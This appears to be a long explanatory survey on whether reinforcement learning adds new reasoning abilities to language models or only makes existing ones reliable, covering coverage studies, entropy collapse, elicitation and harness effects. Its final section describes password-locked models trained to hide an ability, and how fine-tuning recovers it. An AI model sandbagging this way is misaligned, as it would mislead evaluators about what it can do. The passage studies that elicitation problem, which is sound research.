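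A model still sometimes makes moves to which it gives a probability below 5%. A move at exactly 5% turns up in about a third of groups of eight attempts, so RL has regular opportunities to reward it. Promoting such a move shows that RL can reverse the model's ranking of moves, but not that it can produce a move the model would never have made. Strengthening wrong moves also limits the gains, because it leaves fewer successes for further training to reward.

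The models' written reasoning also changed unevenly. During RL, they considered more alternatives at each point and proposed better moves, but they did not look further ahead. Even after 1,000 updates, the 50-million-parameter model seldom wrote out complete four-move solutions. Shen and colleagues analyzed very few models this way, so the balance between helpful and harmful changes could be different in a large language model.

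### Why an early curve does not reveal the ceiling

Shen and colleagues could estimate asymptotes for only one model size because a curve that is still rising contains little information about where it will stop. The formula with an asymptote shows why. Well before the midpoint, it is approximately

R(C) ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀) × (C/C_mid)^B.

A run with a high asymptote and a late midpoint therefore gives nearly the same early results as one with a low asymptote and an early midpoint. The invented run from before has an asymptote of 0.61 and a midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours. A second invented run has an asymptote of 0.92 and a midpoint of 8,000 GPU-hours. After 1,000 GPU-hours, their success rates are 0.362 and 0.369, a difference that would be easy to miss in noisy measurements. After 64,000 GPU-hours, they are 0.592 and 0.851.

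The early part of a curve can't even show that there is an asymptote. Several groups describe RL progress with a log-linear law, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the success rate. Meta reported this pattern for its Muse Spark model in 2026, both for success on a single attempt and for at least one success in 16 attempts. Those results were for the training problems, so they don't show how much the model improved on new ones. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports that *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) also uses a log-linear law. Shen and colleagues use one too in the formula above, where the second part grows with the logarithm of C.

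The two laws give similar values over a limited range of compute because a short piece of a smooth curve is almost straight. The table compares the invented run with a log-linear law that has the same value and slope at 4,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Law with an asymptote | Log-linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.403 | 0.401 |
| 4,000 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| 8,000 | 0.507 | 0.509 |
| 16,000 | 0.548 | 0.562 |
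| 64,000 | 0.592 | 0.670 |
| 256,000 | 0.605 | 0.777 |

The laws differ by at most 0.002 between 2,000 and 8,000 GPU-hours, too little for any realistic experiment to detect, but by 0.17 at 256,000 GPU-hours. The log-linear law would give a success rate above 100% past about 4.5 million GPU-hours, so it must eventually fail. Shen and colleagues derive their log-linear law as a local approximation to a curve with an asymptote, and warn against reading it as evidence that RL can improve a model without limit.

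*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* extended two runs to nearly twice the compute used to fit its log-linear prediction. One run flattened, while the other stayed closer to the prediction.

Even among formulas that have an asymptote, the choice of formula affects the estimated asymptote. Khatri and colleagues also fitted a power law, A − D/C^B, to their longest run. Using the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave an asymptote of 1.0, which would mean solving every problem. Without the first 5,000 GPU-hours, it gave 0.74. Their preferred formula gave 0.645 both times, close to where the run ended. When compute is far above C_mid, the two formulas are nearly the same, and the power law also gave the right asymptote when fitted only to later data.

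This is a good reason to prefer their formula for RL on a fixed set of problems, but the formula's estimates are stable only within limits. Their fitting program considered only asymptotes between 0.45 and 0.80, so it could not have returned 1.0. The estimate of 0.645 was well inside that range, and the run confirmed the estimate. When a run stops soon after its midpoint, the estimated asymptote depends much more on the assumed formula.

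### When the model's attempts become too similar

One explanation for the flattening is that RL uses up the variety it needs. Researchers measure this variety by entropy,

H = −Σ p ln p,

where the sum covers the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If a model chooses among four equally likely tokens, H is 1.39. If it is certain of the next token, H is 0. The quantity e^H can be read as an effective number of options, which is four in the first case and one in the second.

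Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, related the success rate R during an RL run to the average entropy by

R = −a × e^H + b,

where a and b are constants fitted to the run. As entropy falls, the success rate rises, but entropy cannot fall below zero. At that point e^H is 1 and the success rate is b − a, the highest value that the formula allows. With invented constants of a = 0.1 and b = 0.7, the success rate is 0.43 at an entropy of 1, 0.54 at 0.5 and 0.59 at 0.1. The maximum is 0.60, so a model with an entropy of 0.1 has almost nothing left to gain. *R^3* (2026) summarises the finding as an early collapse of entropy that makes performance level off too soon.

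*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, describes the collapse in the variety of a model's attempts as a feedback loop. RL raises the probability of successful attempts, which makes the model's attempts more alike. The model then discovers fewer new ways to succeed, so later updates reinforce an even narrower range of answers. More groups of attempts also get identical scores, so they provide no learning signal.

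Reinforcing success can also raise entropy. If a model chooses between two tokens and training raises the less likely one from 10% to 20%, entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.50. If training raises a token from 90% to 95%, entropy falls from 0.33 to 0.20. To prevent entropy collapse, *UloRL* (2025) leaves a token in a correct answer out of the update if the model already gives it a very high probability. In tests with three models, entropy fell gradually under ordinary training but rose with this change.

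*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a more direct remedy, which is to add a term to the training objective that rewards entropy. It tested two strengths of this term, one five times the other, and the stronger one prevented collapse better and gave better test results. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces most of the collapse to tokens from attempts that scored above average. Adjusting how much these tokens count in the update controls entropy and improves performance.

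Better scores after a given amount of training could mean a higher asymptote or just a faster approach to the same one. Telling these apart requires fitted curves, which Khatri and colleagues used to examine a common remedy for falling entropy, loosening the clipping limit. The usual limit is a 20% rise in a token's probability, which takes a token at 1% to only 1.2% but a token at 80% to 96%, so rare tokens gain very little from each batch. *DAPO* raised the limit to 28% to give rare tokens more room. As Khatri and colleagues raised it, the asymptote rose to a maximum and then fell. Moderate loosening can therefore raise the asymptote, although the experiment doesn't establish that the change in entropy was the reason.

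Other results from the same study make it unlikely that entropy alone sets the ceiling. Runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048 lost entropy at almost the same rate per update, yet the run with the larger batch did much better on separate benchmarks throughout training and had a higher fitted asymptote. Cui and colleagues' formula fits these results only if a and b change with the batch size, in which case the maximum, b − a, would also depend on the training recipe. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* also found that performance can keep improving without a loss of entropy, and that the relationship between the two varies by task.

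Entropy can also fall much more for some of a model's choices than for others. In the 50-million-parameter chess model, the entropy of the chosen move fell by about half during RL, from 1.37 to 0.71, while the entropy of the tokens in its written reasoning fell only from 0.54 to 0.49. Move entropy also remained higher on hard puzzles than on easy ones. An average over all tokens could hide both differences, and it doesn't show whether the model has settled on correct or wrong answers.

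## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes existing ones reliable

In the chess experiments, RL often promoted good moves that the model already made occasionally. If all of RL's gains were like that, the base model would set a ceiling that RL could not raise, and a developer could find out what RL will achieve by sampling the base model often enough. To test this, researchers compare coverage before and after RL.

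### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for models trained with verifiable rewards. For mathematics, the researchers tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on six problem sets, ranging from school arithmetic to AIME, a difficult American competition for secondary-school students. The models made 128 attempts per problem on most sets and 1,024 on AIME. The researchers also tested models that write code and models that solve mathematics problems containing pictures.

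With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models did better than their base models. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every problem set. On Minerva, one of the six mathematics sets, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version within 128 attempts. On AIME, two other RL models started as much as 30 points ahead, but their base models still overtook them.

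The RL models also solved few problems that the base models had not. Of 30 AIME problems, the seven-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the RL version solved 20, including one that the base model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues then trained a seven-billion-parameter model themselves and measured it at several points. The table gives percentages of competition problems solved.

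| Updates | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After the first 150 updates, accuracy kept rising quickly on the training problems but rose by only three points on new ones, while coverage fell on both. But when the same researchers compared six RL algorithms on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, all six ended with slightly higher coverage than the base model (96.4 to 97.4% within 256 attempts, against 96.2%).

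### How accuracy can rise while coverage falls

Coverage over many attempts depends almost entirely on problems the model rarely solves. Suppose a test has two problems, and RL raises the success rate on one from 20% to 90% but lowers it on the other from 2% to 0.1%.

| Attempts | Average coverage before RL | Average coverage after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 8 | 49% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 61% |
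| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

The RL model is four times as accurate, but the base model catches up at about eight attempts and is far ahead at 256. By 10,000 attempts the difference disappears, because the RL model can still solve the second problem, though very rarely.

Lost variety accounts for only part of the drop in coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised the RL model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a small KL penalty, which should keep the model closer to its base, left accuracy about the same and made coverage considerably worse.

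They explain the lack of new solutions by comparing language models with Go programs. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by RL from scratch and kept improving, so RL can produce abilities that a network did not start with. But a language model chooses among vastly more possible outputs than a Go program does, and random search among them would almost never earn a reward. Pretraining makes RL workable by steering the model towards sensible answers. It also confines the search to answers close to the model's habits, since an answer that departs far from them is usually nonsense and earns no reward.

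Yue and colleagues also measured the perplexity of the RL model's answers under the base model, which is lower when the base model assigns them a higher probability. On two AIME problems, it was as low as for the base model's own most typical answers. They conclude that the base model could already produce the RL model's reasoning. This is weaker evidence than the coverage results because perplexity, like the average loss in pretraining, barely changes when the base model assigns a very low probability to a single decisive token.

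### Lucky guesses and short runs

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that guessed blindly 1,024 times would get the right answer at least once on 64% of the problems, so high coverage may reflect luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On the school arithmetic set, the base model solved 25 of these problems, and 24 had at least one sound solution. On AIME, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge clearly.

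Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) pressed the objection in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They counted an attempt as a success only if a language model judged both the reasoning and the answer correct. On this measure, an RL-trained model stayed ahead of its base on AIME even at 1,024 attempts. The judge can make mistakes, but Yue and colleagues checked only a few AIME problems by hand, so guessing may well explain part of why base models catch up in mathematics when given many attempts. Guessing is a poor explanation for programming, where the base models also overtook the RL models, because a wrong program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

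Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) raised a different objection in *ProRL*, that the earlier runs were too short. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 updates on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instructions. They report that it solved problems its base model failed in every attempt, and that it improved most where the base model had been weakest. The run in the table above lasted only 450 updates, but its coverage fell throughout, so more updates of the same kind would probably not have reversed the trend. The wider range of training problems in *ProRL* is at least as likely as the longer training to explain its gains.

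### Coverage that rises on some tasks and falls on others

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found both rises and falls in performance within the same models. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT by RL on 48,000 mathematics problems and gave each model 1,024 attempts at every test problem. One test was BoxNet, a planning task in which coloured boxes must be moved to their targets, sometimes through another square.

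| Model and test | 1 attempt, before and after | 1,024 attempts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, BoxNet | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34% → 51% |
| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1% → 7.3% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90% → 83% |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 77% → 83% |
| Qwen, MATH500 | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% |
| Qwen, programming contests | 19.7% → 25.8% | 63.1% → 63.7% |

The changes in AIME coverage are too small to interpret. Each set has 30 problems. After RL, the Qwen model no longer solved two problems from the 2024 set. The base model had solved one of them three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once, about as often as blind guessing would. On the 2025 set, the RL model solved two problems that the base model had not, one of them through a single correct answer. A sixth test, GPQA-Diamond, consists of four-option multiple-choice science questions. The base model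 reached 100% coverage on it, but nearly any model would do the same by guessing 1,024 times.

The BoxNet results are much harder to attribute to chance. The Gemma model solved 14 problems that its base had never solved and lost none. If gains and losses were equally likely, a result this one-sided would occur about once in 8,000 comparisons. On one of these problems, correct attempts rose from 0 to 749 out of 1,024. The model also became less reliable on problems it could already solve, so its single-attempt accuracy fell.

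Some losses were just as large. A version of the Qwen model that also trained on coding problems became able to solve 12 more programming contest problems but lost the ability to solve 22 others. One of the lost problems asks for a sum of differences over up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, for instance by sorting the numbers first. After RL, every program the model wrote for this problem was too slow.

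### Choosing among strategies

The same study compared the model's strategies before and after RL on mathematics. For each of 240 questions, a language model labelled the strategies used in 16 answers from before RL and 16 from after. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 answers after RL used binary search, a faster method that halves the search range at each step.

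The 12.7% may include strategies that RL did not invent. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers, so a second batch from the base model would also contain some strategies missing from the first. The binary search example is a clear shift in preference, but the base model might still use that method in as many as 17% of its attempts.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* explains the mixed results with a simplified model of how an answer comes about. The language model first picks a strategy from a fixed library and then carries it out. When RL makes a strategy more likely on a training problem, the change spills over to similar problems. With one training problem, the rule is

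new probability(z) ∝ old probability(z) × r(z)^c,

where z is a strategy, r(z) is the factor by which training multiplied its probability on the training problem, and c measures how similar the two problems look to the network. With many training problems, the factors multiply.

Suppose that training makes algebra 100 times as likely relative to an exhaustive search, and that the right strategy always succeeds. On a new problem with a similarity of 0.5, algebra becomes ten times as likely relative to search. If the problem needs algebra and the model used it in 1% of attempts before training, it now uses it in 9%, and coverage at 64 attempts rises from 47% to 99.8%. If the problem needs search and the model used that in 10% of attempts before training, it now does so in 1.1%, and coverage falls from 99.9% to 51%. Whether training raises or lowers coverage therefore depends on the training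 data, the test and the base model's initial preferences.

This model assumes a fixed library of strategies, so RL never adds one. It shows that coverage can widen without new strategies, but it cannot show that RL never creates them.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

A reasoning model can also gain accuracy by answering before it runs out of tokens. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, separated this effect from others in 20 published RL models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The study compared each one with the model it started from, using mathematics and physics problems and eight attempts per problem. All the starting models already wrote out long reasoning.

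Accuracy under a token limit is the share of attempts that finish multiplied by the share of finished attempts that are right. Suppose a base model finishes 60% of its attempts and gets half of those right, for an accuracy of 30%. After RL, it finishes 90% and gets 55% of those right, for an accuracy of 49.5%. Of the 19.5-point gain, 16.5 points come from finishing (0.30 × 0.55) and 3 from reliability (0.60 × 0.05). Yang adds a third part, reach, which is the RL model's score on problems that the base model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the base model's score on problems that the RL model also finished eight times and got wrong every time. The subtraction matters because either model can miss a problem eight times by bad luck.

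With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in accuracy. Much of the RL models' advantage disappeared when the base models had a higher limit. On problems where RL had helped at 4,000 tokens, the RL models scored 0.68 and the base models 0.44, but the base models scored 0.80 with 64,000 tokens.

For 16 of the 20 models, the base model nearly always finished within the token limit used in training. On physics, these models gained an average of 3.2 points from reliability and 0.2 from finishing, and reliability rose in all 16. Reach never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets.

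Even those few apparent discoveries mostly failed to hold up. On four of the starting models, Yang took 121 physics problems that only the RL model had solved and gave the base model 56 more attempts at each. The base model solved 87. Another 22 were no longer solved only by the RL model when both models answered again, and in nine the answers differed only in form, which left three. Yang read another 23 problems without running new attempts and found two more that held up, for a total of 5 out of 144.

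Yang also compared successful RL solutions with failed base ones on 40 problems that the base model solved one to four times in eight attempts. In 12 cases, the difference was in the answer's format or the grading. In the other 28, language-model readers identified 26 decisive steps, all of which also appeared in the base model's own attempts. The base model often wrote the right step even in failed attempts but didn't follow it through. This fits the view that RL makes known steps reliable, as does the finding that some ways of sampling from a base model match RL without further training.

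The definition of reach is strict, however, because it excludes problems that the base model never solves if any of its eight attempts is left unfinished. These excluded problems account for about a tenth of the gain for models with ample token limits and about a third for the others. Counting them would raise the reach of ProRL v2, a successor to the model in *ProRL*, to 6.7 points. ProRL v2 also accounts for two of the five physics solutions that held up. Across the 16 models whose training length is known, though, longer training was associated with only slightly greater reach.

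The main physics set also makes a low figure more likely, because it includes only problems that another eight-billion-parameter model solves at least sometimes. A harder set without this filter still gave a reach of at most 1.8 points. Physics was a small part of the training data for nearly all the models, but the maximum reach was still only 2.1 points on competition mathematics, which they did train on.

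### An agent that searches

Agents, models that act through tools over several rounds, might gain more from RL because each result they retrieve can change what they do next. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, using a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and a search tool. Some questions took two linked searches, such as finding out who directed a film and then finding that director's nationality. RL and supervised fine-tuning used the same 200 training questions. Each model then made 64 attempts at each of 100 new linked questions, with up to five rounds of search per attempt.

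The base model solved 77 questions, the RL model 81 and the supervised model 73. RL gained five questions and lost one, which is too small a change to support the researchers' description of it as a genuine expansion of what the agent can do. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen 22% of the time. RL also gained five and lost one on a simpler kind of question, which needs two independent searches. Together, ten gains and two losses are more suggestive, with a probability of about 4%, but they still come from a single training run.

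The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is somewhat stronger. The RL model solved nine linked questions that the supervised model missed, and the reverse was true of one. Supervised training also reduced the average number of different search sequences the agent used per question from 40 to 15, while the RL model averaged 45.

On the linked questions, the RL model was slightly less accurate than its base model with one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) and more accurate only with larger numbers of attempts, the reverse of the usual pattern in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to reweighting, meaning that RL makes the agent favour those of its existing strategies that more often lead to a right answer. Neither model benefited from more than two rounds of search, so RL did not teach the agent to search for longer.

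### Routes to an ability the base model lacked

Imitating a stronger model is the most direct way past a base model's limits. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The trained version had clearly higher coverage at every number of attempts they tested. Unlike RL, imitation does not require the model to produce the right answer itself first.

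RL can also create what is in practice a new ability by making existing ones more reliable. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time. About one attempt in a million will succeed, too few for any test described here to detect. If RL on shorter problems raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the success rate on the 20-step problem becomes 36%.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a language model a set of invented functions that transform strings of letters, then trained it by RL on problems that apply one function to the result of another. The model learned to compose functions it had not seen together, and to chain more functions than any training problem had contained. Training the model to imitate correct solutions to the same problems did not produce these abilities. Some of the skill carried over to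 a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations.

In *DELTA-Code* (2025), Sun and colleagues tested whether RL could teach a model to solve problems that the base model had failed in every one of many attempts. They built families of artificial programming problems and trained models on them. On some families, the reward stayed near zero for a long time, then accuracy rose abruptly to almost 100%. An all-or-nothing reward gives no signal while every attempt fails, so the researchers began with partial credit. A program that passes four tests out of ten then scores higher than one that passes three, which gives RL something to strengthen before the first complete success. The resulting skill extended to variants of the same problems and to new combinations, but much less to problems that needed a different kind of solution.

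*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) helps explain when RL adds abilities. The researchers pretrained small models from scratch on artificial reasoning problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. RL increased the share of problems a model could solve at least once in 128 attempts only when the RL training problems were somewhat harder than those in pretraining but not out of reach. On problems the model had already mastered, RL only made it more reliable, and on far harder problems the model succeeded too rarely to learn. Adding mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL that uses material closer to the target task, gave better results than RL alone with the same total computation.

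Giving a model hints or part of the solution during training can help it solve a hard problem, but it is less clear that the model learns to solve such problems without help. Two of the models Yang examined were trained this way. QuestA puts part of a reference solution into each training prompt, and KnowRL adds hints to most of its prompts. On the harder physics set, these two had the greatest reach of the 20 models, though it was still under two points. Both were trained on the same problems, so the choice of problems may explain their lead just as well as the hints do.

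Yang also tried several ways of teaching an eight-billion-parameter model to set up physics problems, which means choosing the relevant principles and quantities before doing any algebra. The methods included putting hints in the prompt and training on a teacher's complete solutions. With hints, the model stated the right setup in 92% of cases during training, up from 55%. On new problems without hints, it scored only one percentage point higher than after ordinary RL, well within the margin of error. After training on the teacher's solutions, it scored five points lower. Repeated RL on 60 hard problems raised the success rate on those problems from 10% to 28% but had no effect on other hard problems. The runs lasted no more than 60 updates, so longer training might still succeed, and most used a single random start.

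### How many failures make an ability new

Whether a gained ability counts as new depends on how thoroughly researchers tested the base model for it. A model that fails every attempt may still have a success rate above zero. The table gives the highest rate that is still plausible after such a result. A model with a higher rate would succeed at least once in at least 95% of tests with the same number of attempts.

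| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Where this number was used |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | Yang, first test for reach |
| 16 | 17% | *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, strategies |
| 64 | 4.6% | Zhai and colleagues |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, coverage |

Zhai and colleagues formally define a problem as solvable if the model would solve it at least once in unlimited attempts. Almost any language model meets this condition for every problem, so a claim that RL has added an ability is useful only if it specifies a number of attempts.

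One natural choice for the number of attempts is the number RL makes on each problem during training. If a run returns to a problem ten times and makes 16 attempts each time, the model gets 160 attempts. With a success rate of 1%, it has an 80% chance of succeeding at least once, which gives RL something to reinforce. In a test of 64 attempts at the same problem, there is a 53% chance that every attempt fails and the problem looks unsolvable. RL can therefore strengthen an ability that a test missed, without any search beyond what the base model already did.

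All these tests used small models by current standards. The models in Yue and colleagues' tests and in Yang's had at most 32 billion parameters, and the experiments on building new abilities mostly used smaller ones. Outside researchers need both the base model and its RL version to compare them, and the developers of the most capable systems rarely publish either. Most of the training runs were also short. The Qwen and Gemma models had 200 updates before their coverage tests. Larger models may gain more from RL because they succeed at hard problems often enough to learn from them. In Yang's comparison, four of the five models with at least seven billion parameters had greater reach on physics than any smaller model. But checking the form of answers more leniently cut the largest model's reach from 1.3 points to 0.4, so the trend with size is uncertain.

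## How latent ability is drawn out and measured

A model that fails a problem may still have a latent ability to solve it, which elicitation could bring out. Elicitation methods range from rewording the prompt to training the model a little further. Stronger methods can reveal abilities that weaker ones miss, but they are also more likely to add abilities the model did not have.

### Instructions and examples

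A prompt changes a model's input but not its parameters. It can make some of the model's existing habits more likely than others by specifying the form of the answer, showing worked examples or describing an expert to imitate. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) define a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt leads to good answers. If the task is to translate French words, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the capability.

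Changing the first word of a model's answer can noticeably improve its accuracy. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by RL on mathematics, which consistently began its answers with "Alright". When they forced the base model to begin with the same word, its accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the way to the RL model's 19.3%. A tester who had only the base model would have had little reason to try that word, so even when many sensible prompts fail, that is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability.

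### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

A tester who has no answer key or set of tests to pick out correct attempts can favour the answers that the model itself considers most probable. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, do this by sampling from what they call the power distribution,

new probability(y) ∝ old probability(y)^α,

where y is a complete answer. They set α to 4 in their main experiments.

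Sampling from the power distribution differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a model starts a solution with method A 40% of the time and then always writes the same solution. The other 60% of the time, it starts with method B and then splits evenly between two solutions, so each has a probability of 30%. A temperature of 0.25 raises 40% and 60% to the fourth power, so the model picks B 84% of the time. The power distribution raises the probabilities of the three complete solutions to the fourth power, so the model picks A 61% of the time. This gives less weight to steps that look likely but lead only to unlikely continuations. Karan and Du consider such steps a common source of reasoning errors.

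Computing the power distribution exactly requires adding up the probabilities of every possible answer, so the algorithm approximates it. It writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position and rewrites everything after it. It then computes the ratio of the new version's probability to the old one's under the power distribution, and corrects this ratio for how likely the model was to propose each version. If the corrected ratio is at least 1, the algorithm keeps the rewrite. Otherwise, it keeps the rewrite with a probability equal to the ratio. After ten proposals, it adds the next block and repeats the process on the longer text. For a typical mathematics answer, this takes about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

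Karan and Du compared the results with models trained on mathematics with GRPO. HumanEval is the set of 164 programming problems that Chen and colleagues used to test Codex.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
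| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

For the Qwen model on MATH500, power sampling achieved 87% of the gain from RL without changing any parameters. Low-temperature sampling alone achieved 67%, so power sampling was not needed for much of the improvement. The Phi results are weak evidence about RL in general, because that RL run barely improved the model's mathematics and made its programming worse.

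Zhang and colleagues retested power sampling and got less favourable results. On MATH-500, it improved three base models by 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points over ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6, but the models still scored about ten points below their RL versions. It gave no consistent gain on AIME. With the smaller Qwen model, the share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%, so the algorithm may work poorly on long solutions. Speed is now less of an obstacle, since *Power-SMC* (2026) reports comparable accuracy from a method that runs 7 to 40 times faster than Karan and Du's.

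Sharpening cannot help when the model's most probable answer is wrong. In another experiment on the AIME problems, Zhang and colleagues sampled from the base model but substituted the RL model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. Accuracy rose to 18.4%, nearly the level of the RL model. When they kept the same opening word and the same rule but inserted the base model's own top choice, accuracy was only 14.7%. Most of the gain therefore depended on a small number of choices that the base model did not rank first, so sharpening would have missed them.

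### Longer reasoning and the software around a model

Longer reasoning gives a network more steps of computation, but it cannot supply a fact the network never stored. Longer reasoning also helps only if the earlier reasoning remains available to the model when needed. That depends on the harness, the software that passes the model its inputs, carries out its actions and controls how much of the history is kept.

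ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the organisation ARC Prize, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives results for OpenAI's flagship model with two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, a step called compaction.

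| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort made a large difference to scores with the standard harness, though low effort did worse than none. It made hardly any difference with the adapter, partly because those scores were already close to the maximum. The best adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run. Both harnesses gave the model all the information it needed to solve the games, so the 37-point difference between the best scores comes from how well the model could reuse its own work.

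OpenAI had already found a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as it reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has a commercial interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra confirm that these settings matter.

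A comparison between models is misleading if the harness changes too. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's result came from the adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

Tools can also add abilities that the network lacks, such as exact arithmetic or access to recent information. In a third harness, Astra could write and run programs. It built separate tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program that predicted guards' movements. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. The model still had to work out what the tools should compute.

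### Models with a password

Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so it may bring out an ability that no known prompt reaches. To test how well it does this, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues trained such models to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model, usually Pythia with one billion parameters, when it did not. They then fine-tuned these models on correct demonstrations, without the password, and measured how much of the hidden performance returned.

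On tasks that require long answers, such as writing programs, solving mathematics problems and explaining errors in code, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. The multiple-choice questions of MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a whole solution. In explaining errors, however, the models never regained the level they reached with the password.

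The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on answers from a weaker model, Llama-7B, outperformed Llama-7B but often stayed far below their hidden level, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of some safety tests, such as one in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

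Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, even when each area had its own password. Some of the effect carried over between mathematics and programming. Demonstrations from an area that had never been locked restored much less performance.

Without good demonstrations, RL that rewarded correct answers recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining errors. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model that almost never solved a problem, so RL had few successes to reinforce. When the locked model produced random tokens instead of weak answers, RL could not recover the ability at all.

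### Hidden on purpose or merely unused

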